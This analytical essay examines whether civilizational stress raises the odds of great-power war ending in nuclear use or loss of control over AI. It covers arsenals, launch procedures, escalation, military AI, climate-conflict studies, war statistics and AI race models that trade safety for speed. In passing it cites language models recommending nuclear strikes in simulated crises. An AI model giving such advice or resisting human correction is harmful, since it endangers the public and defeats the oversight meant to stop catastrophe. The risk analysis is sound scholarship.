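# Nuclear and AI catastrophe as outcomes of military conflict under civilizational stress

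## Nuclear forces, military AI and the routes from war to catastrophe

Writers on global risk usually treat nuclear war and disasters caused by artificial intelligence as separate subjects. Others link the two through war between great powers, the states able to fight a major war far from their borders, today mainly the United States, China and Russia. They argue that civilizational stress, meaning several large strains on societies at once, such as scarcity, climate damage, economic shock and political breakdown, makes these states more likely to fight each other. The states would use AI in their sensors, planning staffs and weapons, and the war could end in nuclear use or in a loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing serious harm. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how nuclear forces work and what military AI does.

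### Deterrence and the arsenals of 2026

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would find unbearable. Between nuclear-armed states, the threat is credible only if the weapons needed to retaliate would survive the attack. A state has second-strike capability when it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, and states pursue it by putting missiles on submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos. When both sides have it, neither gains much by striking first. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines strategic stability as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first.

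Counterforce, an attack on the opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities, threatens that stability. A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to fire them early and, in a severe enough crisis, to fire them first.

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 2,440 of these were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The remaining 9,745 were in military stockpiles, about 130 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

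| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

All of these figures are outside estimates, and those for Chinese and Indian deployments are especially uncertain. The world total is far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300, but most of the fall came in the 1990s (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*).

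China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. The Pentagon put the number of warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes that as feasible but dependent on many unknowns, including how many new silos China will fill and how many warheads each missile will carry. The projection seems to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, while the Pentagon's 2025 report describes slower production. SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 warheads during 2025, whereas reaching 1,000 by 2030 would take roughly 75 to 95 more a year. American agencies have overestimated China's growth before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. Even 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile.

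The readiness of China's warheads may matter more here than their number. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so most of the force could not fire at a few minutes' notice. The Pentagon believes this is changing. Since 2022 it has described a Chinese policy of "early warning counterstrike". This is close to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. The Pentagon also judges that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, though Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. China reaffirmed in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

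New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads. The table shows higher figures because it counts every weapon at bomber bases and, for the United States, about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied and that President Trump called for a new treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, but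 there are no inspections to verify compliance.

Either side could quickly deploy more warheads if the promise failed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Russia could in theory load hundreds more warheads onto missiles and bombers already in service. In TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, a US Air Force spokesperson says the service can still put several warheads on each of its land-based missiles, which now carry one.

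Diplomacy has not filled the gap. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals. The dialogue may also achieve little. The same three states have held formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) finds that those talks have produced no tangible results on arms control.

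### From a warning to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American system, describes its two governing demands as "always" and "never": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off without that order. These demands conflict because extra checks guard against a mistaken launch but take time that a real attack might not allow.

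Infrared satellites give the first warning of a missile attack by detecting the exhaust of a rising missile. Some minutes later, ground radars, such as those in Alaska, Greenland and northern England, track the missile over the Arctic. Both Russia and the United States require two independent methods of detection to agree before they authorise retaliation, reasoning that a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to produce a matching fault in another.

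Officers then assess the early data in the first of a series of secure conference calls. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders of the nuclear forces. Only the president has the authority to order nuclear use. A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase containing war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis.

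The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several radio and satellite channels at once. Aircraft trailing long antennas relay it to submerged submarines at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater. The crews check the message against sealed codes issued beforehand, and no crew member can launch alone. Unlike a land-based missile, a bomber can turn back after take-off.

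For an attack from another continent, all of this has to fit into 15 to 30 minutes. Against missiles from a nearby submarine or a regional base, there may be only a few minutes. Hays gives no fixed time for each step, but figures for China's new satellites give a rough guide to the first stage. According to a Pentagon assessment reported by Kristensen and Korda, they can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If the American system works at a similar pace, an intercontinental attack leaves 11 to 27 minutes for radar confirmation, the conferences, the president's decision, the message and the American launch, and the president has only the time that the other steps don't use.

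The pressure to decide quickly applies only to a government that wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land. A government could instead wait for the first explosions, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with what survives, chiefly its submarines. The United States deliberately does not say which it would do. Besides deterring attack, second-strike capability lets a leader who doubts a warning wait to see whether it is true.

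### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can lead to nuclear use in different ways. It is deliberate when a government intends it. For example, a state losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a government's deliberate act has an effect on its opponent that it did not intend. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Pakistan could have read the strikes as the start of an attempt to disarm it. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, which shows that leaders can contain this danger.

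Accidental escalation results from a technical failure, a false alarm or an unauthorised act. In November 1979 a training tape produced signs of a Soviet attack at the North American air defence command. Officials held a threat assessment conference, found the warning false and did not convene the missile attack conference. If a president had believed the warning and ordered a launch, the order would have been deliberate, but the escalation would still count as accidental because a false alarm caused it.

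The difference matters for AI because a remedy for one kind of escalation may not prevent another. Better sensors could prevent a false alarm, but they would not stop a leader who has decided that using nuclear weapons is better than defeat, and they might make a counterforce strike look more feasible.

### What military AI takes in and puts out

"Military AI" covers programs that share little beyond their methods. Sorting them by function makes it easier to see where an error would enter a crisis.

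| Function | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and warning | Infrared, radar and sonar signals | Detections, tracks, and a classification such as "missile" or "decoy" |
| Intelligence analysis | Satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages, written reports | Identified objects, unusual patterns, estimates of what an opponent is preparing |
| Planning and targeting | Intelligence estimates, maps, the position and readiness of forces | Ranked target lists, matches of weapons to targets, proposed courses of action |
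| Autonomous weapons | The weapon's own sensor data and a mission that people set in advance | Movement, choice of target and, in some designs, an attack |
| Language-model assistants | Questions and documents in ordinary language | Summaries, translations, draft plans and advice |

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text. Assistants built on such models overlap with the analysis and planning tools, and all of them can serve as decision-support systems, which analyse data or propose options for a human who makes the decision. Their mistakes can do harm only if someone acts on them, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack an object it has misclassified unless its designers put a person between the classification and the attack.

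Every nuclear-armed state keeps its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems secret, so it is hard to establish how much they use AI. AI already contributes to many of these systems, and Kristensen and Korda report that it is commonly assumed to be used mainly for support, which includes predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems. The two accounts are compatible, since the first concerns present use and the second concerns where the militaries are heading, but outsiders can check little of the evidence for either.

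AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three places where it may enter: NC3, nuclear delivery vehicles and conventional forces. One such delivery vehicle is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself. They concentrate on conventional forces because of entanglement, which means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, communications, bases or delivery systems. American early-warning satellites, for instance, watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks. If an adversary launched an AI-assisted cyberattack on such a satellite to help win a conventional battle, the United States could mistake it for an attempt to stop it from detecting a nuclear attack.

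Hays argues that well-designed AI could also help by making warning data clearer, which would leave more time for more people to confer before a decision.

### The claim as a chain of probabilities

Put as a chain, the claim runs from stress, through rivalry or war between great powers, to nuclear use or an AI catastrophe. Let S stand for severe civilizational stress, W for a great-power war or a rivalry close to one, and C for a catastrophe of either kind. The probability that all three occur is

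P(S and W and C) = P(S) × P(W | S) × P(C | S and W)

where the upright bar means "given". The last factor covers two outcomes, nuclear use and an AI catastrophe. Its value is the probability of each added together, less the probability of both, all of them given stress and war.

Suppose, for illustration, that severe stress has a probability of 50 percent over some period, war given stress 10 percent, and catastrophe given both 20 percent. The product is 1 percent. Doubling the estimated chance of war under stress would double the product, but if catastrophe in such a war were nearly impossible, the product would stay close to zero however likely stress and war were.

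The product also doesn't show whether stress contributes to the risk. If war were just as likely without stress, at 10 percent, and just as likely to end in catastrophe, the chain would still come to 1 percent, but stress would have no effect on the risk. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one itself. Stress qualifies only if it raises the probability of war, P(W | S), above its level in calmer times, or makes the wars that do occur more dangerous. The same test applies to AI. Wars could turn nuclear with or without AI, so the test is whether AI raises that probability, lowers it or leaves it about the same.

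For these reasons, evidence for one link is not evidence for the whole chain. A finding that droughts increase local violence would be only weak evidence for the link between stress and war, because a fight over grazing land is very different from a war between China and the United States. A language model's choice of nuclear strikes in a simulated crisis is evidence for the link between war and catastrophe only to the extent that real commanders would follow such a model's advice. Analysts also cannot take a probability for each link from a different setting and multiply them, because the chance that a war turns nuclear may depend on what started it. A government that goes to war because its economy is collapsing may accept risks that a secure one would refuse.

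## Whether civilizational stress makes great-power war more likely

Few researchers have tested directly whether severe stress raises the probability of war between great powers. Such wars are rare, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much stress the world is under in a given year. The evidence comes instead from studies of hardship and violence, nearly all of which look at violence within countries, and from statistics on how often large wars break out.

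### Stress, polycrisis and the size of a risk factor

The strains that make up civilizational stress may be unrelated. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reserves the narrower term "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems, such as energy, food and international security, that cause or worsen one another and significantly damage humanity's prospects.

Some researchers separate stresses, which build up over years or decades, from triggers, which take days or months. In their account, a crisis needs both. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses included opaque securities and banks' large holdings in one another, and the trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers. If war works the same way, stress would mainly raise the chance that an incident between great powers, such as a collision at sea, turns into a war. It would do less to cause such incidents.

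Lawrence and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could end in mass violence. Economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders win power, those leaders cooperate less with other countries, and the loss of trade and cooperation deepens the turmoil. They present this as a hypothesis for research and say the outcome is not inevitable. Their examples, including Venezuela, Turkey and Russia, are countries where they think part of the loop has operated. Testing the hypothesis would also require studying countries that went through similar turmoil but kept trading and cooperating with others.

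The philosopher Toby Ord treats great-power war as a risk factor in its own right. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. To measure what war contributes, Ord estimates the total risk over the next century twice, once with the risk of war at today's level and once with it at zero:

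contribution of war = total risk at today's war risk − total risk at zero war risk

Ord puts total existential risk at about one in six and guesses that a tenth of it would disappear if great powers were certain not to fight, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points (16.7 − 15.0). This figure includes indirect effects that a list of separate dangers would miss, such as an arms race that leads governments to take risks with a new technology. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* leaves out those indirect effects and gives a rough guess of 0.05 to 2 percent for the chance that war itself causes an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The upper end of that range is forty times the lower end, which suggests how little data supports either figure.

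The same subtraction, applied one link earlier in the chain, would measure how much stress adds to the probability of great-power war.

### Why stressed great powers might fight

The most familiar argument is that a state short of food, water or fuel may try to seize what it can no longer buy. Japan in 1941 partly fits. It depended on American oil, and after the United States cut off the supply in response to Japanese expansion, Japan went to war partly to take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The fit is only partial because the shortage came from a rival's embargo and Japan was already fighting in China. A great power can usually buy a scarce resource for far less than a war would cost, so scarcity seems most dangerous where trade has already broken down or where a government expects a rival to cut off its supply.

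A leader in trouble at home might also seek a conflict abroad to rally the public. Political scientists call this diversionary war. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 amid an economic crisis and protests. The wider evidence gives the idea much less support. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. One plausible reason is that leaders can lose office if a confrontation fails.

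M. Taylor Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) counted 23 territorial disputes between China and its neighbours since 1949 and found that China had offered concessions in 17. It often did so when it faced unrest at home, because it wanted its neighbours' help in controlling restive border regions. This finding runs directly against the diversionary argument, though China was weaker for most of that period and might act differently now. The loop that Lawrence and colleagues describe suggests a milder version of that argument, in which leaders who have blamed foreigners for hard times do not plan a war but find it harder to back down in a crisis.

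Shifts in relative power could lead to war even without an angry public or a shortage. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but would have only a 40 percent chance in ten years, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the declining state now, but only 30 later. The rising state could promise it a permanent share of 65. Both would prefer that to war now, since the declining state would get 65 instead of 60 and the rising state 35 instead of 20. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand a new division that leaves the other side with little more than 30, and no court can hold it to its promise. If the declining state cares enough about the later years, it fights now. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard account of this commitment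 problem.

Stress affects the motive for preventive war only if it harms one state more than the other. A depression that shrank the American and Chinese economies by the same proportion would leave their relative power roughly unchanged. Nuclear weapons matter more because they raise the losses from war. If those losses rise from 10 to 80, fighting now is worth 70 − 80 = −10, and the declining state would do better to give up the whole prize. Second-strike capability should therefore weaken the motive for preventive war, unless a government believes it can keep the war limited or destroy the other side's weapons first.

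Lawrence and colleagues cite Graham Allison and Robert Gilpin for the claim that most transitions from one leading power to another have come with major war. Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. The count depends on which rivalries Allison chose to include, and both cases from the nuclear age ended without war.

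Stress could also weaken the arrangements that governments use to contain a confrontation, such as treaties, inspections, hotlines and regular talks. The expiry of New START without a replacement is a recent example, but it also shows why the direction of cause is hard to establish. Russia suspended the treaty a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so a war had damaged the arrangement before its loss could make another war more likely. Bad relations could also make officers more willing to believe a false warning of attack.

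### What the climate studies measured

Researchers have studied climate more closely than most other sources of stress, partly because changes in the weather come close to a natural experiment. A government cannot cause a drought the way it can cause a recession.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, gathered 60 studies that used this feature of the weather. They excluded any study that only compared one place with another, since Norway and Nigeria differ in far more than temperature. The studies they kept compare each place with itself over time, using versions of this equation:

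conflict(i,t) = β × climate(i,t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is a place and t is a period. The term μ accounts for permanent differences between places, such as geography, θ accounts for changes that affect every place in the same period, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β is then the effect of an unusually hot or dry period on conflict in the same place.

Hsiang and colleagues' median estimate was that violence between individuals rose 4 percent, and conflict between groups 14 percent, for each standard deviation towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall. A standard deviation measures how far conditions in a place usually stray from their average. Giving more weight to the more precise studies lowered these figures to 2.3 and 11.1 percent. All 27 modern estimates for temperature showed an increase with warming. But the effect on group conflict varied widely, with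 the middle 90 percent of the estimated distribution running from a 5 percent fall to a 32 percent rise.

Later work has lowered the estimated average effect of climate on conflict. *Climate change and conflict*, by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, summarises an update covering 80 studies and estimates that the climate change expected by 2050 will raise group conflict by 4.9 to 9.8 percent. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, puts the underlying effect at about 2.5 percent for a moderate worsening of conditions, with many regions expecting two to four times that much warming. That 2.5 percent is less than a quarter of the 2013 average for group conflict, though Burke and colleagues call the new estimates only "somewhat smaller" than the old ones. The abstract of the update, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, describes the effects as still meaningful in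 size and highly statistically significant.

All of these are relative increases. If a district has a 10 percent chance of group violence in a given year, a 10 percent increase raises that chance to 11 percent.

Because such results had divided the field, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to find out what its leading researchers could agree on. They interviewed 11 experts for six to eight hours each, then brought them together for two days. They had chosen the experts partly because they had reached different conclusions in the past. The experts' best estimates of how much of the past century's conflict risk climate had influenced ranged from 3 to 20 percent. They ranked four of 16 causes of conflict well ahead of climate: low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They also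 judged climate's influence to be the most uncertain of the 16.

The experts expected climate's influence on conflict to grow. On average, they estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 percent of conflicts so far. Assuming that societies otherwise stay as they are today, they put the probability of a substantial increase in risk at 13 percent at about 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and 26 percent at about 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 percent.

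Critics also say that researchers look for a link between climate and conflict mainly where fighting has already happened. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths since 1989 appear in the climate-conflict literature almost three times as often as others. Former British colonies, where records are better and many people speak English, also appear more often. Hsiang replied, according to the blog New Security Beat, that the critics had neither found an error in earlier work nor shown how the choice of cases could change its findings. A later paper, *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, found that researchers do pay more attention to countries under greater climate stress, contrary to an earlier result, but that their preference for convenient places was even stronger than critics had thought.

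This criticism weakens case studies more than statistical studies like those Hsiang and colleagues collected. Comparing Kenya in hot years with Kenya in cool years doesn't produce a false effect just because Kenya is prone to conflict, though it can't show that Portugal would respond the same way. Of the 22 studies of modern group conflict in the 2013 review, 19 included African countries, so they overlapped heavily and provided less independent confirmation than the same number of unrelated studies would.

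More recent work has mostly narrowed the claim that climate causes conflict. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) finds strong support for the idea that climate causes conflict indirectly, by damaging incomes or government, and reviews several criticisms of the idea that it does so directly. Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* (2026) reports that armed conflict is more likely during El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, mainly in regions that El Niño makes drier. It reports no credible relationship in regions where El Niño brings more rain. A scientist quoted in Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* (2026) argues that climate mostly changes when and where existing weaknesses turn into violence.

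### What carries over to great powers

Most of this evidence concerns riots, rebellions and civil wars. Mach and colleagues left out wars between states because they thought combining very different kinds of violence had confused earlier debates. Hsiang and colleagues report that civil war is rare in rich countries and does not depend strongly on climate there.

The proposed mechanisms also do not transfer easily to great-power war. One is that a failed harvest leaves a farmer with less to lose by joining a rebellion. Nothing similar happens when a government with a professional army decides whether to attack another nuclear-armed state. Great powers also have more means of softening a shock. Burke and colleagues cite research in India, where a public employment guarantee weakened the link between poor monsoons and a long-running insurgency. If a rural jobs programme can do that, a rich state's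 budget should be able to absorb a good deal of a shock. The experts in Mach and colleagues' study also noted that scarcity can push people to cooperate when they have to agree on how to share what is left.

An indirect route to great-power war, through civil wars that attract outside powers, looks more plausible. More civil wars would mean more places where the forces of great powers could meet. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) reports 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the highest number on record. American and Russian forces both operated in Syria for years, and in February 2018 American aircraft killed fighters from a Russian mercenary company there. Neither government escalated. One case can't show how often such encounters escalate, but it does show that they need not lead to war.

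The climate studies are therefore evidence that one kind of strain modestly increases violence in poor and badly governed places. They provide very little evidence about how several strains acting together would affect the United States, China or Russia. The argument depends on that combined effect, which remains a matter of judgment.

### How often large wars happen

The other approach is to look at the record of wars. If large wars have become much rarer since 1945, any effect of stress today starts from a low baseline risk of war. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the best-known case for a decline, argues that violence of many kinds, including war, has fallen over the long run. Similar claims have proved wrong before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was plainly in steady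 decline.

Pinker counts war deaths as a share of the world's population rather than in absolute numbers, which makes older wars look larger. This is a reasonable way to describe an individual's danger of dying in war, but it does not measure how often wars begin, which is what matters for the chain of probabilities.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships, that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came about 93 years apart on average, with very wide variation. If such conflicts occur at random at a constant rate, the probability of sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52 percent. Scaling the deaths to today's population, as Pinker prefers, reduces the average gap to 35 years and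 the probability to about 18 percent. Even 18 percent is too high for sixty years without such a conflict to prove that the rate has changed. Cirillo and Taleb's more careful statement is that the data support neither a change nor its absence, though they sometimes write as if they had refuted the decline in war.

Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. He measured how often states used force against others they could realistically fight and found no long-term decline, although the rate dropped after the Cold War. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow very deadly once they began.

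Aaron Clauset worked out how much longer the peace would have to last to count as a trend. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested a model that Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of weather forecasting, proposed in the 1940s. In this model, wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a power law:

Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α)

where x is the number of battle deaths. Among the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, a new one began every 1.91 years on average. The power law fitted those with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α at about 1.53. It follows that the share of wars exceeding a given size falls by a factor of 10^0.53 when the size rises tenfold. Of the wars that reach 10,000 battle deaths, about 30 percent reach 100,000, and about 30 percent of those reach a million. With sizes spread this widely, long quiet periods and sudden disasters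 can both occur without any change in the underlying risk.

Clauset called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939, part of the period above | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The drop in large wars after 1940 is consistent with chance. Clauset simulated many histories by keeping the historical starting dates of wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from the full record. Although the underlying risk never changed, 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one from 1940 to 2003. At the post-war rate of one large war every 12.8 years, the peace would have to last about another 100 years after 2003 to be statistically distinguishable from luck. With no large wars at all, it would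 have taken a few decades less, but Russia's war in Ukraine has already ruled that out.

The test covers only 95 wars, so it could miss a change that wasn't dramatic, and Clauset accepts that substantial evidence supports mechanisms that promote peace, such as alliances and trade. The long peace may also describe Europe better than the world, since wars became more common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Some researchers do find a break in the record. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists 1950 and 1965 as candidate dates for wars between states, and the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 for a broader sample of wars. These dates are so far apart that it is hard to attribute the breaks to any single cause, including nuclear weapons.

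The same weakness limits what these statistics can show about stress. The years from 1914 to 1939 included a world war, an influenza pandemic and the Great Depression, as well as the densest run of large wars. A run that dense appeared in about 11 percent of Clauset's simulations, which included no effect of stress. The record is therefore compatible with stress having no effect on large wars or a sizeable one.

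### A worked base rate

One starting point for a forecast is the base rate, or how often great powers have gone to war in the past. If the Korean War, in which Chinese and American armies fought each other, was the last great-power war, there have been none in the 73 years since it ended in 1953. An annual risk of 4 percent would still produce such a run about one time in twenty (0.96^73 is roughly 0.05), so the record since 1953 alone can rule out only annual risks well above 4 percent. A 4 percent annual risk would add up to about 64 percent over 25 years.

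Clauset's model, based on two centuries of wars, gives a lower figure, though for a narrower event. In this model, the probability of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. The annual probability p solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.57, so p is about 0.56 percent, which gives 13 percent over 25 years. The estimate excludes smaller wars between great powers, such as the Korean War. It also relies on a record in which the largest wars came before states had nuclear arsenals, which may have lowered the chance of war while raising the number of people it could kill.

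Suppose, for illustration, that severe stress prevailed in a quarter of those years and doubled the annual risk. To keep the same average, the risk would have to be 0.45 percent in calm years and 0.90 percent in stressed ones. Over 25 years, the cumulative risk would be 11 percent without stress and 20 percent with it. If stress raised the annual risk by only 10 percent, about the upper estimate for the effect of climate change on group conflict by 2050, the 25-year figures would be 12.8 and 14.0 percent. No existing study shows which assumption is closer to the truth for great powers, and there have been too few great-power wars to settle it.

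## How rivalry pushes states to field military AI early

Rivalry can make a great-power war more dangerous before it begins, because armed forces that fear falling behind have a reason to field AI systems they have not finished testing. The evidence on whether they do so is recent and patchy.

### The security dilemma and software

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours into arming too, because they cannot be sure of its motives. All of them may end up less safe than before, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the standard treatment, argues that the dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Border fortifications do well on both counts because they cannot advance, and outsiders can see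 this.

Defensive military software is hard to tell apart from offensive software. A program that recognises incoming missiles so that a ship can shoot them down may need little change to recognise the enemy's launchers. Rivals also cannot see how well the software works. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, and inspectors under New START could count warheads, but a drone looks the same before and after an update that halves its error rate, and whether its makers tested it for two years or two weeks. Neither side wants to open its systems to inspection, because a rival who learned how a target-recognition program works might also learn how to fool it. Each government therefore has to guess, and cautious planners tend to assume the worst.

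Suppose two states must each decide whether to finish testing a system or field it early, and that the outcomes are worth this much to the state making the choice:

| | Rival tests first | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | 4 | 0 |
| Field early | 3 | 2 |

Both states most prefer that both test before fielding. But if q is the probability that the rival tests, testing first is better only when 4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), that is, when q exceeds two-thirds. A government that is 60 percent sure of its rival's caution will therefore field early, even if the rival is cautious. Inspection could raise that confidence for missiles, but it is much harder to see what would raise it for software.

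### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how much safety competitors would give up for speed in a race to build the first very powerful AI. They note that the model also fits other technology races in which coming first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

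Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is that it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

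Here s is one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time, and the expected payoff would have been 0.5.

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
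|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding a third team raises the risk in all three columns, although extra teams can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Less enmity always lowers the risk. If civilizational stress makes great powers more hostile to one another, the model would represent that as higher enmity. Raising µ also lowers the risk, because teams gain less by cutting corners when capability decides the race.

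The effect of information is less intuitive. When each of two bitter rivals knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, so even the strongest possible team takes only half the precautions it could. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead:

s = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability) / e, up to a maximum of 1

In the AI race modeled by Armstrong and his co-authors, a leading team can take precautions if its lead is wide, but takes none if it knows the runner-up is level with it. They conclude that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

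Later models mostly contradict the original result that rivals face more danger when they know more about each other. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports a finding that making capabilities public reduces risk, except where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. It also describes a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader who is far enough ahead shares some technology with the laggard in return for its leaving the race, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high shared risk of disaster would each stop if their rivals stopped. When they can't easily observe whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to quit. This seems closer than the original result to the position of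 two militaries with secret software, whose problem is more that neither can verify the other's restraint than that they know too much about each other.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the number of competitors also matters. In the model, firms shift towards speed when an industry's fixed resources are split among more of them.

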